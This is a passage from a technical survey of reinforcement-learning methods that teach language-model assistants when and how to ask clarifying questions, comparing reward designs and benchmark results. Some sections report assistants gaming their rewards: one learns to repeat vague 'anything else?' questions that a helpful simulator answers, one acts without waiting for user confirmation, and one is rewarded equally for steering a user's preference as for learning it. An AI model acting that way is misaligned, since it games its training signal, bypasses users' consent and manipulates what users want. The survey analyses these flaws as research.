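In a further experiment, the assistant could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. The Llama 2 version trained with double-turn preferences asked a question on about 56% of queries and scored 24.3. That is far below the 32.8 of the version that always asks, but nearly half of users avoided an extra turn. An assistant that asked just as often, but at random, scored 23.4, so choosing when to ask added only about one point.

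Zhang and colleagues report a 3% gain over earlier methods in judging when to ask a clarifying question. Their main measure is how well the assistant recognises unambiguous queries that it can answer correctly straight away. On Llama 2, their method scored 61.9%, compared with 60.1% for a prompt that has the model reason about ambiguity and 57.7% for a separate classifier.

The classifier agreed better with people about which queries were ambiguous than the double-turn method did, at 59.0% compared with 53.7%. That isn't necessarily a failure of the double-turn method, because people who label ambiguity don't consider what the assistant knows. If the assistant doesn't know who earns most in either sport, learning which sport the user means won't help, so the tie rule favours answering.

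Before DPO, the assistant learns to copy example questions that GPT-4 wrote. Some were written to distinguish between answers that annotators had listed, and others to distinguish between answers that Llama 2 had produced. After DPO, the assistants that had started with questions based on Llama 2's answers scored 0.6 to 2.4 points higher. The combination did best, which suggests that it helps to ask about what the model is unsure of as well as what people find ambiguous.

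Most of these results rely on separate models to ask and answer. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two models' weights, F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points. *STaR-GATE* trains one model to do both, which is harder but closer to how people use an assistant. The double-turn method also stops after one question, so it can't learn to ask for a ticket's date and then its time.

### Looking ahead from each reply

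Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. They score each reply by simulating what might happen after it. Their multiturn-aware reward for a reply *a*, given the history *h* and the user's goal *z*, is

MR(*a* | *h*, *z*) = E[*R*(*h*, *a*, *f*, *z*)],

where *f* is a simulated continuation of the conversation and the average runs over possible continuations. The score for the whole conversation is

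*R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

Task success compares the final result with a reference, for instance by running tests on code. The token term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write. A judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1, based on how engaging the assistant was and how well it tried to understand the user.

One of their examples shows why the rest of the conversation matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant writes one immediately, but adds unrequested steps such as converting everything to lower case. The trained assistant first asks about choices such as which tokeniser to use. A judge that sees only the reply prefers the immediate code. A check on whether the task is complete gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Simulating the rest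 of the conversation gives the question a much higher score, because the user's answer leads to code that passes all the tests.

Running every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues look only *w* turns ahead, where a turn is one user message and one reply. They use *w* = 2 and average over three continuations. The window's length determines which questions can be rewarded. In the cinema ticket example, *w* = 1 is too short because the assistant has to guess the time after asking for the date, so guessing immediately scores slightly higher. With *w* = 2, it can ask for the time as well.

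Even then, the date question earns credit only if the assistant then asks for the time in the simulated continuation. The estimate depends on the assistant's current behavior, so a good opening question may look useless until the assistant learns what to do next.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The simulated user knew the goal but had instructions to start with a vague request, to put in little effort and to make occasional mistakes. The goal was to recreate an article from the website Medium, solve a programming problem or solve a hard maths problem. The researchers first used the reward to select replies for fine-tuning, then tried DPO and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The table gives the untrained model, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and three of the trained versions:

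| Measure | Untrained | Prompted | Fine-tuned | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Documents: thousand tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 68 | 78 | 92 |
| Code: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Code: thousand tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
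| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 42 | 41 | 52 |
| Maths: correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Maths: thousand tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.59 | 2.37 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 58 | 52 | 60 |

In their headline figures, Wu and colleagues compare the online DPO version with the prompted model and report average relative gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. In absolute terms, task performance rose by 1.8 points on documents, 2.0 on code and 4.0 on maths. The maths gain corresponds to 33 correct answers out of 200 instead of 25, which could easily be chance on its own. The overall result is more convincing because performance rose on all three tasks while the conversations got shorter.

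The interactivity gains are harder to interpret because the evaluation judge gives its highest mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and training maximised the same kind of score. Asking can therefore raise the assistant's reward even when the reply doesn't improve the result. On coding tasks, a question and reply of 100 tokens lower the reward by only 0.05, so a modest rise in the judge's score is enough to offset this.

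Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of looking ahead in an ablation on documents. They replaced the multiturn-aware reward with one of three rewards computed immediately after the reply: a judge's rating of helpfulness, task success alone, or the full score without any simulated continuation. Compared with all three, looking one to three turns ahead produced shorter conversations, higher interactivity and documents closer to the original. The comparison with the full score is the study's best evidence that the simulated future matters, because both rewards contain the same terms. Larger windows generally did better, but the researchers chose two turns to limit computation.

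Three continuations also give a rough estimate. The untrained model solved 11% of the maths problems. If each continuation succeeds that often, all three fail about 70% of the time, and the ranking of replies then depends only on the length penalty and the interactivity judge.

The lucky-guess problem applies here as well, because the reward compares replies for one goal at a time. It probably does little harm in these tasks. A model given a vague request for an article is very unlikely to produce the right one by luck, so asking is a good idea for almost every goal. In the recipe example, where 70% of guesses succeed, the DPO version could learn to guess.

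Wu and colleagues then tested the assistant they had trained on code by having it answer questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. Its tendency to ask carried over better than its judgement about when to ask. Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 people, whose ratings are better evidence of whether the questions were welcome.

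*DiscoverLLM* (2026) retests this approach with users who have not yet worked out what they want. In one example, the simulated user is vaguely unhappy with a draft story about a corporate fugitive. The assistant offers three distinct directions, and the user realises that they want a cyberpunk setting with stolen technology. Although the assistant learned to do this on creative writing, it matched or beat its baselines, including a CollabLLM model, when it talked to CollabLLM's own simulated user. Offering options can therefore partly replace asking a question, especially when the user couldn't have answered "What setting would you like?"

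### What each method needs

The main practical difference between these methods is how they recognise a good ending, and how much text they have to simulate to find one:

| Method | Source of the right answer | Scorer | Simulation behind each training choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | GPT-4, from the persona | Probability of the reference answer | Ten conversations, best one kept |
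| Dou and Liu | GPT-4, from the persona | Probability of the reference answer | Ten conversations, best and worst kept |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human annotators | Exact match | Six questions, with one reply and one answer for each simulated user |
| Wu and colleagues | Article, tests or solution | Task measure, length and judge | Three continuations of up to two turns for each candidate reply |

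Exact matching takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but it works only when the right answer is a few words long. It can't score a vegetarian recipe, for example, because there is no single correct one. Scoring by the probability of a reference answer can work for recipes and interview advice, but that probability also depends on wording unrelated to the user's needs. A judge can accept several good answers, but the assistant may learn the judge's preferences along with the user's.

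*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses both a simulated user and a program to score conversations about questions with known answers. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user extracts an answer from the assistant's response, using the interpretation it had in mind, and the program compares that answer with the correct one. The simulated user has instructions not to rely on its own knowledge. The assistant can earn reward by listing the answers to several interpretations, so it can learn to hedge as well as ask.

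The amount of simulation depends on how often the trainer has to compare replies. *STaR-GATE* simulates ten conversations to obtain one example, then fine-tunes the model on every question in it. If that conversation contains a useful question about diet and a useless one about the colour of the kitchen, the model is trained to ask both. *CollabLLM* compares different replies to the same history, so it can reward the diet question separately. With at least two candidates per turn, this takes 12 or more simulated turns for every turn of the training conversation, if each continuation runs its full length.

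*SpeakRL* (2025) questions whether a simple outcome reward is enough to teach a model to ask consistent and meaningful questions. It uses a judge to score the clarifying questions themselves, so the assistant gets feedback even when the final answer fails for an unrelated reason, such as a bug in code that the user had specified clearly. The drawback is that a question can again earn credit without improving the answer.

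## Rewarding each question by the information it brings, and teaching when not to ask

An outcome reward doesn't show which question helped. Like fine-tuning on the best conversation, GRPO reinforces a useless question about the kitchen along with a useful one about diet. Over many conversations the useless question should get no net reinforcement, because it appears in bad conversations as often as in good ones, but averaging out its effect takes a lot of simulated dialogue. Training also makes the right question less likely when the assistant asks it and then spoils the recipe for some other reason.

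GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which all the conversations get the same score, for example when the user is vegetarian and all five end in carbonara. Even a group with mixed scores can't show whether asking would have helped if none of its conversations contains a question.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often all five conversations in a group scored the same early in training. With Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 31% of groups on ColBench, a programming task in which the user knows the detailed requirements. The figure was 38% on UserGym, a set of eight games and tasks such as planning a trip, and 76% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

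### How much the reply changes the next message

InfoPO, the method that Kong and colleagues propose, adds a separate score for each turn. Let *a* be a question, *o* the user's reply and *a*′ the assistant's next message, which is *L* tokens long. The question gets the score

*r* = (1/*L*) [log π(*a*′ | *h*, *a*, *o*) − log π(*a*′ | *h*, *a*, ∅)],

where ∅ means that the trainer has replaced the reply with the words "No information found". The next message is the same in both terms, so the trainer computes its probability twice and doesn't have to simulate any new conversations. Training took about 1.6 times as long on average.

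In the recipe example, suppose the whole recipe is a single token and that, without a reply, the assistant offers carbonara 70% of the time and the aubergine dish 30%. After "I'm vegetarian" it always offers the aubergine dish, so the question scores log(1/0.3) = 1.20. After "I eat meat" it always offers carbonara, so the question scores log(1/0.7) = 0.36. The average over users is 0.61 in natural-log units (nats), or 0.88 bits, which is the information gain of the diet question. A question about the kitchen scores zero because the reply does not change the choice of recipe.

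Kong and colleagues prove that the average score equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the assistant's next message. Their proof compares the actual reply with an average over all the replies the user might have given. The method instead compares it with one fixed placeholder, "No information found", and divides by length, so in practice the score only roughly equals the mutual information. The assistant may respond to the placeholder by asking again. Any real reply then changes what it does next, so the question earns credit even if the assistant could have predicted the reply.

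The trainer standardises the turn scores within each group to get an advantage *A*_info, does the same with the outcome scores to get *A*_out, and combines them:

*A* = *A*_out + β *g* *A*_info, with *g* = 1/(1 + e^(σ/*T*)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome scores in the group, and β and *T* are constants. If all the conversations have the same outcome score, σ and *A*_out are zero, *g* is at its maximum of one half, and the assistant learns from the information score alone. As the outcome scores spread out, *g* falls towards zero and the assistant learns increasingly from the outcome reward.

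Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO on the same three sets of tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, against three other reinforcement learning methods and two prompting methods. InfoPO's average score over 13 measures was 0.455 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.481 with Qwen3-4B. The best competing methods reached 0.410 and 0.416, and the untrained models 0.267 and 0.326. One of the 13 measures goes well above 1, so it affects the average more than the others do. With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoPO's clearest gain was in programming, where it completed 42.6% of tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best competing method. On the customer service tasks, it gained at most 1.3 points.

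An information score could reward vague invitations such as "Tell me more about what you want", which draw long replies from a helpful simulator. To check, Kong and colleagues sorted questions into targeted ones, which concern a field the task needs, and generic open ones. Among the top tenth of turns by information score, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic. Those shares partly reflect how often the assistant asks each kind of question. More convincing evidence is that targeted questions still scored higher when the replies were equally long, and that the correlation between score and length was only 0.157. Without the gate *g*, the assistant asked generic questions much more often and its conversations got longer.

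### How much the reply helps to predict the right answer

InfoPO rewards a question when the reply changes the next message, whether or not the change is an improvement. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use the right answer, *y*\*, to tell the difference. Their method is called CIGAsk, and it scores a question by

IG = log *P*₀(*y*\* | *h*, *a*, *o*) − log *P*₀(*y*\* | *h*, *a*, ∅),

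where *P*₀ is a frozen reference model and ∅ again stands for a missing reply. This is close to the score in *STaR-GATE*, except that the trainer computes it with and without one reply instead of once for the whole conversation. The score can be negative if the reply misleads. The trainer clips it to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3.

CIGAsk adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether human annotators labelled the request ambiguous. The assistant gains 0.3 if it asks at least one question about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous request straight away or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request straight away earns no bonus.

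One of their examples is a request about a company's accounts: "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019, and the user wants 2019. A model that was only prompted to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained assistant asked which period the user meant and got the right figure. Suppose the frozen model gives the 2019 figure a probability of 0.5 without a reply and 0.95 once it has read the year. The information score is then log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64, which adds 0.19 to the reward:

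| Assistant's choice | Right answer | Information | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the period, answers correctly | 1 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 1.49 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Guesses 2019 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Guesses 2018 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The totals are only a guide, because training standardises the information scores separately. They do show that a lucky guess no longer scores higher than a good question. The bonus alone can't separate the two questions, since it is 0.3 for both.

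This reward still can't teach a model to ask questions if it never samples any. If no conversation in a group contains a question, each one loses the same 0.3, and the penalty disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. CIGAsk also compares a question's information score only with those of other questions in the group, so a lone question gets nothing from that part of the reward. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 example conversations that included questions, but it never asked one in evaluation. The first questions in reinforcement learning presumably came from rare samples.

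The main test uses 1,952 requests about financial tables and text from a dataset called PACIFIC, with GPT-4o as the user. F1 measures how well the words of the answer match the right one, and all the rows are for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | F1, all requests | F1 after a question | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.581 | none asked | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome reward | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
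| Outcome and information score | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome and bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The information score makes the questions more useful, and the bonus makes the assistant ask them. Using both worked better than using either alone, though each setup was trained only once. When the researchers repeated the training on other datasets, F1 on passages of text rose from 0.638 after fine-tuning to 0.724. On short factual questions, most of them ambiguous, exact matches rose from 10.9% to 51.1%.

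Freezing the reference model mattered a lot. When the assistant in training computed its own information scores, F1 fell to 0.607, below the 0.744 reached without an information score. Li and colleagues explain that the score then changes whenever the assistant does, so training has no stable target. InfoPO also relies on the current assistant's probabilities, but it measures something else, so this result doesn't directly apply to it.

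### Useless facts and delayed benefits

The kitchen question is a useful test for these scores because it brings a full bit of information but has no value. InfoPO gives it no credit if the assistant ignores the reply. But if the assistant's next message opens with a compliment on white kitchens, the question earns credit, because the reply made that message much more probable. CIGAsk gives it no credit in either case, because knowing the colour doesn't help the frozen model predict the right recipe.

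In InfoPO, only the outcome reward discourages pointless questions. When Kong and colleagues removed it and trained on the information score alone, the average fell to 0.312 and 0.319, which for the smaller model is slightly worse than no training.

A question is harder to score when most of its benefit comes later. In the cinema example, with four possible dates and four possible times, an assistant that looks one step ahead undervalues asking about the date, because most of the gain comes only once it also knows the time. CIGAsk's score uses logarithms, so if the frozen model's probabilities are accurate, the question about the date scores log 4 ≈ 1.39, and the question about the time scores the same.

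InfoPO does less well here. After the user says "Friday", the assistant asks "What time?", as it would have for any other day. The date matters only for the booking one turn later, which InfoPO doesn't count when scoring the date question. In the idealised version of the score, the question gets no credit. In practice it probably gets some, because an assistant that reads "No information found" is more likely to ask for the date again.

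Other questions score zero under CIGAsk but earn a reward from InfoPO. Suppose the assistant asks who the pasta is for, and the user says it's for a friend. If the friend is as likely to be vegetarian as the user, the answer makes the right recipe no easier to predict, so CIGAsk scores the question at zero. But the assistant now knows to ask about the friend's diet, and InfoPO rewards the first question because its answer changes what the assistant asks next.

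Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, deal with delayed benefits by mapping out the possible conversations before training. They take a complete request, hide some of its details and build a graph as follows:

1. At each point in a conversation, an outside model proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers each one.
2. Each node in the graph is the set of details recovered so far. Asking for the date and then the time leads to the same node as asking for them in the opposite order.
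3. The trainer follows several randomly chosen paths onwards from each question. A path scores the quality of its final answer minus a penalty for each turn.
4. The question's reward is the average score of those paths, plus an immediate reward for each new detail in the reply, up to a cap.
5. The trainer standardises the rewards of the questions proposed at the same node and fine-tunes the assistant on all of them, giving each a weight of exp(*Â*/β), where *Â* is the standardised reward.

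They call the method DialogGRPO. Fine-tuning doesn't require running a simulated user, because the graph already contains every reply. The researchers score final answers by coverage, an F1 measure from 0 to 1 that compares them with the full list of goals and details. When they left out the average over later paths, coverage fell by 0.06 to 0.07, but the assistant recovered almost as many details per question. This fits the ticket example, in which an assistant without lookahead favours whichever question brings information immediately.

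The method shares a weakness with imitation. The outside model sees the hidden details when it proposes questions, so it may ask about a private room only because this user wants one. The comparison at each node can't correct for that, because all the candidates there concern the same user. Every weight is also positive, so the assistant learns to copy all the proposed questions, some more strongly than others. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' argument that the assistant learns which questions are valuable instead of copying the outside model.

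### Asking only when something is missing

Most models ask far too rarely for over-asking to be a problem. Zhang and colleagues built a test, VagueBench, from requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. It contains 250 complete requests, each with two vaguer versions. "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" when only the goal is vague, and "Help me work on this article" when most of the details are missing as well.

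None of the seven models tested asked questions on more than 10.8% of the vague requests in any set. GPT-5.4 reached that figure on the vaguest set but asked questions on only 1.6% of the requests with a vague goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked questions on about 8 to 9% of each set, Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 2 to 4%, and four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on at most 3.6%. Bigger models didn't consistently ask more often.

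The researchers then tried to change the behaviour of one of the open models, Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows how often each version asked a question before answering:

| Version | Vague goal | Vague goal and details | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Planning questions by simulating replies | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
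| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask far more often, but it asked about as often on complete requests as on vague ones. Planning had the same defect, while training made the model selective. On vague requests, DialogGRPO gained about six points over supervised fine-tuning, or roughly two standard errors. On complete requests, the two differed by three requests out of 250. DialogGRPO's questions were also somewhat better, recovering 0.76 and 0.87 hidden details each, compared with 0.64 and 0.80 after supervised fine-tuning.

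The restraint more likely comes from the shape of the training conversations than from the comparison between candidate questions. The conversations stop once nothing important is missing, when the assistant has the equivalent of a complete request. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparison, which they say discourages asking when no candidate would bring much. But under their formula, equally useless candidates each have a standardised reward of 0 and a weight of 1, so the assistant still learns to ask them. Supervised fine-tuning also produced almost the same restraint without any such comparison.

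Better questions explain only part of the improvement in the answers. After DialogGRPO training, coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests and from 0.49 to 0.64 on those with a vague goal. It also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the assistant almost never asked a question. The assistant seems to have learned to address more of the listed details in any answer, which could account for the whole gain on requests with a vague goal.

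It is also debatable whether an assistant should ask about 88% of those requests. Most people who read "Work on this article, five bullet points" would guess that the user wants a summary. Two annotators said that at least 96% of a sample of such requests needed a question, but they saw the complete request beside the vague one, which makes the missing part look more important. VagueBench counts any question about a vague request as correct, regardless of how much it would burden the user or how safe a guess would be.

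The habit of asking carried over only partly to another dataset. On AmbigQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a released *CollabLLM* model on VagueBench, where it asked for clarification on only 3 to 4% of the vague requests. The same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so on 77 to 82% of them after training with DialogGRPO. *CollabLLM* was trained on documents, code and maths, so learning to look ahead in those tasks evidently doesn't teach a model to ask questions in general.

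### Labels and penalties

CIGAsk trains on mostly clear requests, and its labels penalise every question about them. Even so, the Qwen2.5-7B version asked about 26.0% of the clear requests in PACIFIC, where only about 16% of requests are ambiguous. At that rate, out of 100 requests, the model would ask about 14 of the roughly 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the roughly 84 clear ones, so more than half of its questions would be unnecessary.

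The information score partly explains why the assistant asked about so many clear requests. Without it, the assistant asked about only 16.7% of them. A reply can help the frozen model predict the answer even when the request was clear, and a gain of more than 1 nat adds more to the reward than the bonus takes away. The base model also matters. With the same training, Gemma 2 9B asked about 81.3% of the ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of the clear ones. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* reports 42.9% and 20.6% for its method on the same base model, although the two evaluations differ.

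Labels also apply the same standard of ambiguity to everyone, regardless of what the assistant knows or how serious a mistake would be. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from the assistant's own sampled answers instead, which would remove the need for labels but would miss cases where the assistant is confidently wrong.

A penalty per question needs no labels. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, tie theirs to the final answer. A wrong answer scores 0, however good the questions were, and a correct answer without any questions scores 1. If the assistant asks *n* questions and then answers correctly, it scores

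1 + *H* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the maximum number of turns, here 5, and *H* is a judge model's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. At *H* = 0.5, a correct answer scores 1.5 after one question, 1.375 after two and 1 after five.

This formula rewards the first question but discourages any later ones. A correct answer after one question scores higher than the same answer without it, even if the request was clear, unless the judge rates the question as completely unhelpful. Consistent with this, on a set of reading-comprehension questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, the trained model asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous ones and 29.5% of the clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o. If both kinds of question are equally common, the trained model makes the right choice 60.0% of the time and GPT-4o 55.5%, so the trained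 model differs mostly in asking more often.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to ask questions partway through its reasoning. For the initial fine-tuning, they found the steps in existing reasoning where a model's next-word predictions were least certain, and had another model insert a question and a reply there. Fine-tuning on these examples lowered accuracy on vague maths problems from 15.2% to 9.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 32.7%, with 1.8 turns per problem. Rewarding helpfulness without the penalty increased the number of turns to 2.63. With the penalty but no helpfulness rating, the model stopped asking too soon and solved only 25.1% of the problems. In a small blind comparison, eight members of the research group preferred the trained model 52% of the time and the original 20% of the time.

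### A fixed number of questions

A limit on the number of questions is easier to set than a penalty, because nobody has to weigh a question against a wrong answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, studied limits in image generation. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. During training, the assistant asked exactly as many questions as there were hidden details, then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the description contained.

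The reward gives every turn in a conversation the same credit instead of scoring each question separately. The total is still right if the assistant always makes good use of what it has heard, because the values of the separate questions then add up to the final score minus the score it could have got by guessing at the start. This was enough for a task in which each reply reveals about one detail and every detail counts equally. Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it wasn't allowed to ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from its questions and not from better guesses.

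Training under the limit taught the assistant which questions to ask but not when to stop, because training never included that decision. When the researchers let it decide when to stop, with a limit of twice as many questions as hidden details, it stopped too early. Depending on the version and the simulated user, it recovered between 7 and 13 percentage points less than when it had to use all its questions.

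Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience at any point, which should have taught it to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient test users and a fixed number of questions, it recovered 65.9% of the details, less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained only with patient users.

Limiting the number of questions doesn't limit their length. With the same number of questions, the trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the simulated users' replies were 7 to 10 words longer. A per-question penalty doesn't discourage long questions either, but a penalty for every word or token, as in REVOIR and *CollabLLM*, would.

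Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the patient-trained version with 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph by describing it and answering questions. The assistant asked a question at every turn, and each person decided when to stop. They answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their images also moved closer to the photograph, even though the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. The impatient simulated users had instead stopped at random.

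## How assistants exploit simulated users that are too helpful

Simulated users differ from people in what they say as well as in when they stop answering. A model playing a user has the whole intent written out in its prompt, and its chat training inclines it to help whoever it talks to. An assistant trained with such a user can be rewarded for behaviour that wouldn't work with a person.

### What a helpful simulator rewards by accident

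Suppose a simulated user asks for a pasta recipe, and its profile lists four details: vegetarian, dislikes olives, cooking for two, and has 20 minutes. If the assistant can think of eight topics to ask about and the profile covers four of them, a specific question reveals a detail half the time. But if the simulator answers "Anything else I should know?" with the next item in its profile, that vague question reveals a detail every time. A reward for uncovering details then favours the vague question, even though a real person might answer "No, I don't think so" and complain about the olives later.

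When a simulated user has a complete profile, the assistant is rewarded for questions that few people could answer, such as a request to rank ten priorities. The simulated user also doesn't get tired, so the assistant can ask a tenth question as freely as the first unless the reward includes a penalty for it. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which simulated users volunteered details before the assistant asked, which raised success rates above the human baseline. An assistant trained with such users has little reason to learn to ask.

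An assistant trained with a simulated user who nearly always agrees can also learn to act without waiting for agreement. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on customer service tasks in an online shop, then hid the user's "yes" when the assistant asked for confirmation. Before reinforcement learning, the model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead without the confirmation 18% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a cooperative user, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward checked only the final state of the shop's database, so the model lost no reward by skipping confirmation as long as the user would have agreed.

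### Learning to ask "anything else?"

The clearest case of a simulator rewarding the wrong question comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They split the assistant into two models. A fixed agent uses tools to carry out shop and airline requests on τ-Bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench. A second model, the clarifier, decides after each tool call whether to ask the customer a question. Only the clarifier is trained, and its reward for a question *a* with reply *o* is

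*R* = (1/*L*) [log *P*(*z* | *h*, *a*, *o*) − log *P*(*z* | *h*)],

where *z* is the customer's full goal, written out in *L* tokens. If the clarifier doesn't ask, the history stays the same and the reward is 0. Unlike CIGAsk's score, this one covers the user's whole goal, and the probabilities come from the clarifier in training instead of a frozen model. That change hurt CIGAsk, but here the average reward rose steadily during training.

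In one example, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic trainers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. Asking her to confirm the exchange she already requested scores −0.05, while asking how she wants to pay scores 0.65 because her reply contains the gift card number. That reply also describes the old shoes again, though the clarifier hadn't asked about them. The description is part of the goal, so some of the 0.65 may come from the simulator's tendency to restate its request.

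Deng and colleagues describe preliminary experiments in which the simulator was instructed to reveal its goal gradually. It treated questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part. The clarifier soon learned to repeat such questions, which earned high rewards in training but failed in harder cases that needed a precise question. They give no figures for this failure. An information score doesn't always lead to this result, since generic questions made up only about an eighth of InfoPO's highest-scoring turns.

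Their solution was a stricter simulator. Its instructions are to answer vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and to give information only when a question is specific and relevant to the current step. They used it for training and kept the cooperative simulator for testing. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the shop and the airline:

| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained clarifier, 8B | Trained clarifier, 1.7B |
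|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Average | 23.6 | 23.0 | 27.3 |

The trained clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, compared with 2.6 for the larger untrained one. There were only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the gain for the Qwen3-8B agent amounts to about two tasks in each set. The improvement across all five agents is more convincing. Missing information explains few of the failures, at least for the weakest agents. The Qwen3-8B agent completed only 18% of tasks even when the customer stated the whole goal at the start.

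These results don't show how much the strict simulator contributed, because no comparison includes a clarifier trained with the cooperative one. Testing with the cooperative simulator is also a weak check on whether the clarifier still relies on vague questions, since that simulator rewards them. The drop in the number of questions is better evidence. With the Qwen3-8B agent, the 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task before training and 1.3 afterwards. A clarifier that relied on vague questions would probably have kept asking them.

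The strict simulator needs only a different prompt, but it gives the assistant no reward for open questions, even useful ones. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 question real people, open questions were among the most effective. A doctor who asks "Is anything else worrying you?" may hear about a symptom that wasn't on any checklist.

The rule also allows other shortcuts. A clarifier could ask about size, colour, material, delivery and payment in one long message, and each part would count as specific. The model playing the user decides what is too vague, so the clarifier may learn which wordings that particular model accepts.

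### A profile and a preference that hasn't formed yet

Deng and colleagues assume that the user's goal is fixed before the assistant asks anything. This is true of their simulated customer, whose goal is in its prompt, but often not of people. They may break a rule they have just stated, as one participant did in the email task, or work out what they want only when they see some options.

If a question can influence what the user ends up wanting, the reward before division by length splits into two parts:

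log *P*(*z* | *h*, *a*, *o*) − log *P*(*z* | *h*) = log [*P*(*o* | *h*, *a*, *z*) / *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*)] + log [*P*(*z* | *h*, *a*) / *P*(*z* | *h*)].

The part with the reply *o* measures what the assistant learned from the user. The part without *o* measures how much the question itself changed what the user was likely to want, and is zero if the user's goal is fixed.

Suppose someone has no preference between carbonara and an aubergine dish. If the assistant asks "Which would you like?", they choose each half the time. If it asks "Shall I make it carbonara?", they agree 80% of the time. The assistant knows their choice once they reply, so it gets a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69 for either question. All of this reward comes from the user's reply when the question is neutral, but 0.19 of it comes on average from steering the user towards carbonara when the question is leading. The assistant therefore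 gets the same reward for creating a preference as for finding one out.

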